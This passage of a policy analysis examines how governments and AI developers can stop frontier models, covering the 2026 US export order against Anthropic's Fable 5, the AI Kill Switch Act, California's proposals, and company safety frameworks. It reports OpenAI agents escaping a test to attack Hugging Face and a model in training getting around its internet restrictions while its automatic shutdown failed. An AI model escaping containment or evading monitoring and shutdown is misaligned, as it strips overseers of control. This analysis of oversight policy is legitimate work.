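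Anthropic's other models were unaffected, and some of the roughly 200 organisations with Mythos Preview, an earlier model, kept access to it, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos (The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, which had been invited to join the same programme, was told it could not. The Next Web thought this gave Anthropic a lot of discretion over who kept access. The letter's wording was partly responsible, because it named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but elsewhere referred to "the Mythos or Fable models", which could be read to include the preview. Participants were initially confused about which models the restrictions covered (Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*).

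The order also gave Anthropic no reason to halt a training run, delete weights or lock out its American staff, because training a model, storing its weights and giving Americans access to it do not transfer it to a foreigner. Work on the models evidently continued. Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 during the suspension, and researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre tested the filter. They probably could not have tested it thoroughly without running the model.

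It is disputed whether the order reduced the danger. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that researchers (reportedly from Amazon) had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, several weaker models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could write the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Shutting down Fable 5 did little to remove this capability if Anthropic is right, because the other models stayed online. If Sacks is right, the order covered the right models but did not restrict Americans who might misuse them.

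The order ended in stages. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but left Fable 5 restricted. Mythos 5, the version with weaker safeguards, therefore came back first, though only for users the government trusted. In the letter, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). A third letter on June 30 ended the requirement for both models, after 18 days.

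By then, Anthropic had a new filter, which it said blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It had also offered the government earlier access to future models. Nobody outside the negotiations could tell which of these changes had been necessary. The original restriction letter had not listed any criteria for ending the restriction, and on June 18 members of Congress had asked what "specific criteria" would do so (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

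### Weights, outputs or access?

The order worked because Anthropic obeyed it, but its legal basis was uncertain. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written three days after the order and before the letter became public, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that the order's legal basis depends on what the government was controlling. He considers three possibilities: the model's weights, the dangerous content it can produce, and any access to the running model.

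The weights fit export law best because they are a technology that someone could copy and take abroad. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, so a control on the weights would not have affected them. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers who might have been needed to fix the problem.

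Controlling outputs would be closer to the government's concern. The export rules cover information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and those items can include software for cyberattacks. If a model wrote such information for a foreign user, its answer might be a controlled export. Rozenshtein thought this was arguable, but it would not automatically justify cutting off people who wanted help with a spreadsheet. The government would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

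A control on all access would justify what the order demanded, but it has the weakest legal support. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend the law to some remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the law did not already cover it. The law firm Mayer Brown adds that the Commerce Department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and that those opinions were still on its website (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

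Once the letter was public, its text weakened the argument about outputs. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, points out that the letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models and did not mention particular outputs. The government therefore needed to show that letting a foreigner send a prompt was a "release" of the model. The essay calls this doubtful, because the user sees an answer but not the weights, the design or the source code.

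The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. A foreign company that sends enough prompts could copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies do this. On this view, selling access to a model gradually gives away the technology. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Experts can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. If that possibility doesn't make sharing a program a release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make selling access to a model a release either.

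One of the authorities cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order also covered friendly countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but says that using this basis for a worldwide restriction, regardless of purpose, was unprecedented. The letter also cited a law that allows temporary controls on new technologies essential to national security. That law may fit powerful AI models better, but it doesn't settle whether using a model counts as exporting it.

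Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The government lifted the restrictions a week later, so a court may no longer need to decide the case. The legal position is awkward for a government that wants a kill switch, because its safest argument covers only the model's weights, and controlling those would not have cut off any ordinary customers.

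### The eight items under existing powers

Suppose the developer is American, sells its current model in Europe, and receives a letter like Anthropic's that names only that model. If the letter is lawful, the two existing powers would apply roughly as follows.

| Item | European Commission, using Article 93 | US export order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer service | Yes, within the EU | Foreign users, or everyone if the developer cannot tell them apart |
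| 2. Copy hosted by a cloud company | Yes, within the EU, if the developer can make the host act | The same users as item 1, if the developer can make the host act |
| 3. Internal agents | Probably not directly | Only use by foreign staff |
| 4. Successor in training | Probably not directly | No |
| 5. Developer's own fine-tuned version | Yes, if it is on the EU market | Unclear, because the letter does not name it |
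| 6. Customer's fine-tuned version | Depends on who counts as its provider | Access through the developer's service, probably; other copies, unclear |
| 7. Older model with published weights | New downloads from the developer, but few existing copies | Probably not |
| 8. Stolen copy | No | No practical effect |

Article 14 does not fit neatly into this table because it depends on how a system is used, not on which model it runs on. Once it applies, a bank could stop its own high-risk system whether it ran on item 1, item 2 or item 6. Neither the bank nor the person pressing the button would have power over anything else.

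The two columns are most similar for the customer service, but the orders divide users in different ways. The Commission can restrict supply in the EU, and online companies already sort customers by location, though imperfectly. The US order divided people by nationality, and the shutdown was worldwide partly because Anthropic could not check it. If a developer began verifying nationality, the same letter would stop much less, because Americans could continue using the model even if it was as dangerous in their hands as in anyone else's.

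Whether the cloud copy can be stopped depends on the developer's arrangements with the host. Lutnick's letter was addressed to Anthropic, not Amazon, but Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke access and both models went offline. A cloud copy can therefore be stopped quickly if the host cooperates, but this case leaves open what would happen if the host refused or if the developer had given up its contractual power to demand a stop. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also warned customers that their own tools and agents might automatically send requests to a restricted model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*).

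Neither power would have worked well against the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were running in an internal test, so there was no customer access to withdraw from the European market, and they could cause damage without a foreign user for an export order to cut off. The Commission could have tried to use its power to request risk-reducing measures, but only after evaluating the model and finding a serious concern. The code of practice would have been the most relevant European text because it covers a signatory's own use of a model, but it would have left the first decision to a company that didn't yet know its agents had escaped.

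An order that names a model may not cover the developer's own fine-tuned versions of it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared an underlying model, yet the government named them separately and lifted the restrictions on them at different times. If the developer had released a third version with different safeguards, a lawyer could have argued that the letter did not cover it. The government could have sent another letter, perhaps within hours, so the gap would matter mainly if officials did not know that the version existed.

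Both authorities would struggle to stop the older model. A European recall would depend on users choosing to delete their files. American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and the Harvard Law Review essay suggests that even Anthropic might have used this exemption for models it never published. The exemption applies more naturally to weights that anyone can download. The thief holding the stolen copy is unlikely to comply with licensing rules, and neither power would help the authorities identify the machine to switch off.

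## What would the proposals of 2026 require to stop?

The Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to restrict Anthropic's models, according to a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu. Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23 to create a clearer power. In November, Governor Newsom released recommendations for a California law. Both proposals assume that companies will keep building powerful models and should be able to stop them. A third proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would forbid some of that development.

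### Four things a company must be able to do

H.R. 9917 would not bind companies directly. It would give the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, 90 days to issue a binding rule. Under the U.S. Congress bill, that rule would have to make each covered company maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference
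- terminate users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
- "shut down such technology"

The bill doesn't define "shut down". Courts usually assume that each item in a list adds something, so shutting down a system should mean more than stopping its inference and locking out its users. But stopping inference already ends every answer to a customer and every step taken by the staff's agents. "Shut down" might therefore also cover training, which the bill never mentions, programs that an agent has started, or the servers themselves. A developer could also argue that the term just summarizes the other items.

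The phrase "stop inference" arguably covers some training by itself. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever scored well, so the run cannot continue unless the model is producing outputs. But this would be a surprising way for Congress to regulate training, and a company reading the rule in the ordinary way probably wouldn't design its shutdown mechanism around that interpretation.

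The text is weaker on throttling, which means slowing a system down, than the sponsors' description suggests. Throttling appears only in a list of graduated measures that the Secretary must *consider* requiring. The list also includes disabling a particular capability and moving any operation that depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

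Moving to a backup is sensible for a hospital or power company that cannot go without a model for long. But the backup might be an earlier version of the same model, which would then keep running during a shutdown. This would be fine if the latest update introduced the fault, but not if both versions share it.

Companies might have to build all this before the government has explained how to shut a system down properly. The Secretary would have 90 days to issue the binding rule, but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system.

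### When the government could order a stop

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that "a covered incident has occurred", in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. What the order demands would have to be proportionate to the kind of incident and its urgency. The Secretary could call on one or more of the four capabilities but wouldn't be limited to them. An order to halt training could therefore be lawful even though the capability duty doesn't mention training. The mismatch may not matter much for training, because a company can usually stop its own training run without special preparation. It would matter more if the order required something that takes months to arrange, such as cutting off copies on another company's servers.

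The bill defines four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

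Only the second kind requires harm. If an agent turned off a logging tool to finish a task faster, that might count as a loss of control, because the bill's examples include altering safety restrictions without permission. The trigger is therefore quite broad when a model misbehaves, although the government's response would still have to be proportionate.

It is much narrower for a model that does what a dangerous user asks. Suppose researchers discover a reliable way to get help with a cyberattack from a public model, but nobody has used the method yet. The model hasn't concealed anything, resisted a shutdown or caused $100 million of damage. The government could try to call the model's behaviour a loss of control, since the developer did not intend it to help attackers, but this stretches a definition that is mainly about systems acting on their own.

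The bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has happened, yet its sponsors presented it as a response to the Fable 5 episode, in which the government was worried about a reported way around the safeguards. In Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, one supporter, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only for the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider when writing the rule.

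None of the four incidents counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Some exclusion is necessary, because a company that had to report every successful test to the government might run fewer of them. But it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies when a model escapes its test environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the exclusion ends once the environment is no longer controlled. The company could answer that it was still conducting "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

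Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that this is an awkward fit for the Hugging Face breach, which began inside an OpenAI test. The timing may explain the mismatch, since Lieu's published copy of the bill is from July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

### After an order

Besides keeping the weights, a company that receives an order would have to preserve the system's telemetry, the data recorded automatically while it runs. It would also have to notify operators and users where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. These steps would be due "as soon as practicable". The bill sets no deadline for the stop itself, although the Secretary could presumably write one into the order.

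The department would then have to verify the company's claim by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or another forensic review. This is stronger than anything in SB 1047's shutdown provisions, but companies would not have to test their shutdown mechanisms beforehand or have anyone else test them. The Secretary could use general powers to investigate and demand documents, but might not learn that a mechanism doesn't work until it is needed.

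A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The deadlines are short by the standards of administrative law, and they favour stopping before the dispute is resolved. The bill has no rule for how an unchallenged order ends, so a company that had fixed the problem would have no set procedure for restarting.

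The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The bill covers only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and the smallest of them could owe a full year's revenue after 25 days at the higher rate. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more than $20 million a day, so it could lose less money by paying the penalty than by stopping. The government would then need a court order, which the Attorney General could seek.

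There is also a generous exception for minor violations and for technical defects that cause violations, neither of which counts if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form, but it could defeat the purpose of requiring a shutdown mechanism. A company whose switch failed in an emergency could call the failure a technical defect, repair it three weeks later and argue that it had never broken the law.

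### Which companies and which systems

H.R. 9917 would cover a system if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. The bill would cover a company that operates such a system or a product that includes it, offers it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates' revenue.

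It is less clear which systems a covered company must be able to stop. Broadband Breakfast describes covered systems as those offered to third parties. If that is right, a model that only the developer's staff use would not be covered. A newly released model might not be covered either, since it earned nothing in the previous year. Fable 5, for example, had been public for three days when the government restricted it.

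The text arguably supports a broader reading. It applies the third-party and revenue tests to the company and defines a covered system by its computing cost alone. The duty is to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which could mean every system the company has that cost more than $100 million in computing, released or not. A developer with one successful older product would then have to be able to stop its unreleased models as well. This seems the more natural reading, but a company would have good reason to argue for the narrower one. Whether the bill covers internal deployment at all depends on which reading is adopted, so the drafters shouldn't leave the question to a court.

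The bill regulates whoever operates a system as well as its developer. A cloud company that sells access to someone else's model and earns $500 million from it would have its own shutdown duty. So would a large software company that built a product on a model it did not train. This avoids a weakness in SB 1047, under which a developer could shrink its duty by giving up control of a copy. However, the bill does not address smaller hosts, and the phrase "of such covered entity" leaves some doubt about whether a hosted copy belongs to the developer, the host or both.

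Publishing weights for download is not obviously a "hosted service", so the bill might not cover a developer for a model it only released this way. Most people who download the model would not be covered either, because they earn far less than $500 million and the bill exempts purely personal, academic and non-commercial use. The bill might also stop covering older models. It prices computing power at the "prevailing" market rate without giving a date, whereas SB 1047 used the price when training began. If the Secretary used current prices and those prices fell, a model that once cost $150 million could end up below the threshold without being changed.

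The Secretary would have to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. For each update, the Secretary would have to consider costs to small businesses, the need to cover work relevant to national security, what the systems can do and how companies make their weights available. The Secretary could also consider anything else they thought relevant.

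The yearly updates would let the department add cheap but dangerous models, which Newsom complained SB 1047 left out, or clarify that unreleased models count. They would also let a less interested Secretary raise the thresholds until the law covered almost nobody. It is hard to judge the bill by its initial thresholds because they might apply only for its first few months.

As of late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it, though from a stronger position, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post and will control the chamber.

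### California returns to the kill switch

Newsom took up the idea again on September 18, 2026, almost two years after he vetoed SB 1047. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported that he was reviving parts of the vetoed bill. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave a state agency until November 16 to advise on whether several changes to the law would be feasible and effective. These included a kill switch for frontier models and regular outside checks that it works, but the order itself did not require any company to build a kill switch.

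An independent verification organisation would do the verifying. These are private bodies that California will license to assess AI models under a law Newsom signed that same month. Ongoing verification would address H.R. 9917's main practical weakness, which is that it checks compliance only after an order. But the executive order gives the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria and application procedures for verifiers, so a shutdown law passed early that year might have to wait until a verifier is qualified to inspect the switches.

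The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed". The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would set baseline safety standards. Companies would also need independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment.

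This combines a capability duty with a power to order shutdowns, as H.R. 9917 does. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters article, adds that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency. A demonstration is better evidence than a written plan, but its value depends on what the developer must switch off. Turning off a public website for an inspector would prove little about whether the developer could stop the agents its staff use or a copy of the model in another company's data centre.

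The official summary doesn't define "shut down". "Their models" most naturally means the models a company has built, whether or not customers can use them, which would include the staff's agents. It could also include copies that the company no longer controls, which was the problem with the first draft of SB 1047. The requirement to test models during training suggests that the state is interested in models before release, but that doesn't necessarily mean a shutdown protocol must cover a training run. Legislators could settle most of this by copying SB 1047's final definition and saying what control means.

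The two accounts also differ on when the state could act. The governor's office refers only to an emergency, while the CalMatters article says the power would apply when companies "refuse to take action" to contain a system. Requiring a refusal would let the state step in only if the developer would not act, which has some appeal because the developer usually knows best how to stop its own system with the least damage. But the state could not act while a developer was unaware that its system was the cause, as OpenAI was for several days in July, because the developer would not yet have refused to stop it. The report's proposal to shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours would help only after the developer had found out.

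It is also unclear how dangerous a system would have to be. In September, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) described a kill switch for "rogue frontier models". By November, the governor's office was referring to "dangerous systems". A model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous but not rogue, so the later wording would cover the kind of case that H.R. 9917 handles badly. These are press releases, so the change in wording may not mean much, but a bill will have to choose between the two. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises California's and Congress's proposals for leaving the triggers undefined. That is a fair criticism of California's summary, but H.R. 9917 does define a covered incident. Its problem is more that the definition may exclude cases the sponsors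 had in mind.

California has no bill yet. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported on December 2 that Newsom was planning another executive order to help state agencies implement new AI rules faster. Agencies could use the order to prepare, but imposing a duty on companies would probably still require a statute.

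### Stopping development instead of service

California's report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". A cap would require the developer to limit its use of the current model's weights to build the next model. Unlike a shutdown, it would let the developer keep selling the current model and let its staff keep using the same weights to answer email.

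A cap on automated AI development would suit a danger that comes from the speed of development rather than from any particular system. If AI agents were improving their successors faster than people could check the results, shutting down the service that customers use would do almost nothing to slow them. The state would need to measure the automation, and the report recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use for it. A legislature could then set the cap as an amount or a share of that computing power. A regulator could check compliance with such a cap more easily than with a vaguer rule against excessive automation, although a company might dispute which computing jobs counted.

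This cap is hard to define too. If it applied only to work done "without human input", a developer could avoid it by having an employee approve each step, even with very little understanding of the work. The CalMatters article describes the recommendation more broadly, as allowing limits on the use of AI to design AI, which could include an engineer asking a chatbot to correct a few lines of training code. A workable cap would have to fall somewhere between the two, perhaps by limiting how much of the research an agent can do before a person reviews it.

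Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI called H.R. 9917 "a great step in the right direction" but said that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would need more work. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban such AI outright, along with systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. An article in the magazine Reason objects that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists.

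This objection about scope has a more serious consequence here than it would for H.R. 9917. An overly broad capability duty would make companies maintain some switches they don't need, while an overly broad ban would stop them from building useful systems, even ones they could easily turn off. Unlike a cost threshold, a list of traits could cover a cheap model that is dangerous and leave out an expensive one that isn't. But traits are harder to measure than spending. A developer can estimate the cost of a training run before it starts, but may not know which abilities the model will have until the run is well under way.

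### The FRONTIER Act and the states

The FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925, is a competing federal bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast does not list shutdown among these subjects, so a California shutdown duty might survive. Independent verification of the kill switch would be at greater risk because it closely resembles an outside audit, so California might be able to require a switch but not an independent check of it.

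Trahan published an outline of a different approach on November 19, which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and replace weaker ones. That would be much better for California's plans. Broadband Breakfast describes the outline as being about the relationship between federal and state law and does not mention a stop power. But Bureau of AI counts federal proposals from the same week among those that would allow emergency shutdowns, so the outline may include a stop power. Trahan had not released bill text by late November, so there was no definition of a shutdown to compare with those in the other proposals.

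### The eight items under the new proposals

Suppose the developer earns well over $500 million a year from its current model, and that this model and its successor each take more than $100 million of computing power. The table applies H.R. 9917's capability duty and the official summary of California's shutdown proposal.

| Item | H.R. 9917 | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer service | Yes | Yes |
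| 2. Copy hosted by a cloud company | The host, if it earns $500 million from the model; the developer, if the copy also counts as its own | Unclear |
| 3. Internal agents | Yes if they use the public model; disputed if they use an unreleased one | Probably |
| 4. Successor in training | Not named, but "shut down" might cover it | Unclear |
| 5. Developer's own fine-tuned version | Probably | Probably |
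| 6. Customer's fine-tuned version | Probably, if it runs on the developer's servers; otherwise only if the customer is a covered company | Unclear |
| 7. Older model with published weights | Not most copies that others run | Unclear, and mostly impractical |
| 8. Stolen copy | No | No practical effect |

Whether H.R. 9917 covers fine-tuned versions depends on how the Secretary counts computing power. The bill does not mention derivatives, and a fine-tune might cost only $2 million. But nobody could have made it without the original training, so it is reasonable to include that training in the cost of its development, which brings the total to more than $100 million. This would make every small adaptation of a large model a covered system, and a developer could object to that, but the revenue test would still exclude most of the people who make such adaptations.

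California's separate cap on recursive self-improvement would mainly affect the staff's agents and the successor in training. It would restrict the agents only while they were designing the successor, so they could keep doing the company's accounts. The superintelligence ban would apply first to the successor, if it was likely to have one of the listed traits. If Reason's criticism is right, the ban could also apply to the current model.

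H.R. 9917 counts it as a covered incident when a model gains access to its own weights without permission, and the Secretary can then order the developer to act. A person's theft of the same weights does not count on its own, even though the thief may be able to run the model just as easily.

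## What have AI developers promised to stop, and what have they stopped?

None of these proposals is law yet, so whether an American developer halts a training run or takes a model away from its own staff depends mainly on the company's policy. Most large developers have published such a policy, often called a frontier safety framework. It lists dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a major cyberattack without human help, and describes what the company will do when a model develops one.

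### The promise made in Seoul

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and the idea spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including those two, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there. Each agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below them. The promise therefore covered training as well as customer access. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no authority could enforce the promise.

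The signatories also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Some missed the deadline. Legislators later took up the idea of publishing frameworks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### Anthropic drops its automatic pause

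Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, matched each level of capability with a set of protections. If the company could not put them in place in time, it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", a line quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, specified more precisely what would stop. If even interim protections were inadequate, Anthropic would take the model out of service, replace it with a less capable one, and delete any weights it could not secure. It would also pause pretraining, the long first stage of training, if the model being trained was already as capable as one that needed stronger security. Few laws or bills cover service, training and storage together in as much detail.

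Version 3.0 replaced this scheme on February 24, 2026. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026), an anonymous critique, a pause now depends on Anthropic's leaders deciding both that the company is ahead in the AI race and that the danger is "material". The policy's reasoning is that if one developer stops while less careful ones carry on, the world could end up less safe. That is a serious argument, but requiring a lead makes the promise weakest when the race is closest, because two companies that are level can each truthfully say they are not ahead, and then neither has to stop.

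*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by the person who led the rewrite, argues that the old promise was never as firm as it looked. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The company has kept revising it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

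Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of these risk reports and approve the reviewers (Anthropic). A critical review might embarrass the company into stopping something, but the power to request reviews doesn't let the Trust order a stop.

On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met one of its revised thresholds, for AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. The day before, it had said it did not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that the November 10 finding rested on expected future models and the company's overall progress. Both statements can therefore be true. But if the danger is the pace of a whole research programme, it is hard for anyone drafting a shutdown rule to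 say which model should stop.

### When OpenAI would halt development

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main thresholds, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards" that would be adequate, according to the framework text quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

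Read literally, the word "specified" means the halt ends when OpenAI has written down the standard, which could be well before it has built the protections. The separate requirement for safeguards during development should prevent that, but the halt clause alone does not. It is also unclear from the clause whether "development" includes testing the finished model or letting staff use it.

A group of OpenAI staff advises on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board can overrule them. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic reasons similarly about competitors, but OpenAI says it would first confirm that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

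The legal status of the halt clause is also uncertain. SB 53 makes a developer follow its published framework, but OpenAI has two documents that might count. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with legal requirements in mind, explains that the Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements", and may define catastrophic risk differently. If a court decided that only the governance document was the framework the law required, breaking the halt clause in the Preparedness Framework might not violate SB 53. A company could divide its documents in the same way to make an ambitious promise without much legal risk.

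### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's response "may" include pausing deployment or further development if the available protections might not be enough, but a pause is not required. Internal councils approve the response, and Google expects to keep changing the framework. The September 2025 version made a change that is useful for shutdown rules. It extended safety reviews, which had concentrated on external release, to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

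Under its simpler framework of February 2025, Meta would not release a model that reached the high-risk threshold, and would stop developing one that reached the critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. Even then, a small number of experts could keep access, so the weights would survive and someone could still run them. The release decision mattered more for Meta than for most developers because Meta had published the weights of many of its models.

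These policies mostly cover whether a company may take the next step with a model. A draft that xAI published in February 2025 also covered systems already in use. It said that if letting a system run would unjustifiably increase the likelihood of a catastrophe, xAI would shut it down completely until the company had a more targeted response. This is closer to what most people mean by a kill switch, although the draft did not say whether the "relevant system" to be shut down included training runs or fine-tuned versions.

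### OpenAI's two pauses

The first real test of OpenAI's framework came in July 2026, when the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI paused inference with its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then checked each job to see whether it could safely resume. The pause was fairly precise because it depended on what a job could do as well as which model it used.

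A broader pause followed. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, disclosed a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and so were many jobs that involved an upcoming model called Astra and had not yet moved to more secure systems. Smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and OpenAI moved safety research to the more secure systems first. The announcement mentioned no halt to pretraining or service to customers.

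OpenAI decided on August 7 that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, and by September 1 it was sure enough to call Astra its first Critical model (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). Some Astra training continued throughout August under the stricter security rules. This may have complied with the framework, even though it doesn't look much like a complete halt to development. OpenAI was not yet certain that Astra was Critical, and it could say that its new security rules supplied the missing standard. An outsider could not easily show otherwise, because the framework lets OpenAI decide both when a model crosses the threshold and when the standard is good enough.

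Outsiders also had little evidence of the pause itself. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news item on the congressman's website, mentioned on August 10 that OpenAI had halted some "internal activities". But OpenAI gave the fuller account only after the two weeks were over, and TechSpot noted that the company never said when the slowdown started or when it would return to normal pace.

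The second pause began after a model in training got around its internet restrictions on September 20. It used a gap in the filtering of web addresses to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

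This time OpenAI suspended training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. It planned to resume after checking its fixes and having people try to break them. It lifted the pause on October 1. The September pause covered evaluations, so it closed off the route used by the July agents, which had escaped from a test. It still applied only to the most capable models, and TechSpot's report mentions no interruption for customers.

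OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the chatbot, ending that run permanently. It planned to start again with better alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. Abandoning a run is a stronger step than pausing it, though the developer can still keep the weights.

The public again had to rely on OpenAI's own account, and the company announced the pause several days after it began. But OpenAI published an incident report that included the failed shutdown, which a company that wanted only to reassure people would probably have left out. This makes its account more credible than a bare statement that training had stopped.

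### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

By November, OpenAI had a more reliable way to stop its research jobs. Its November 18 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, sets out protections for research, internal deployment and release to customers, including a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

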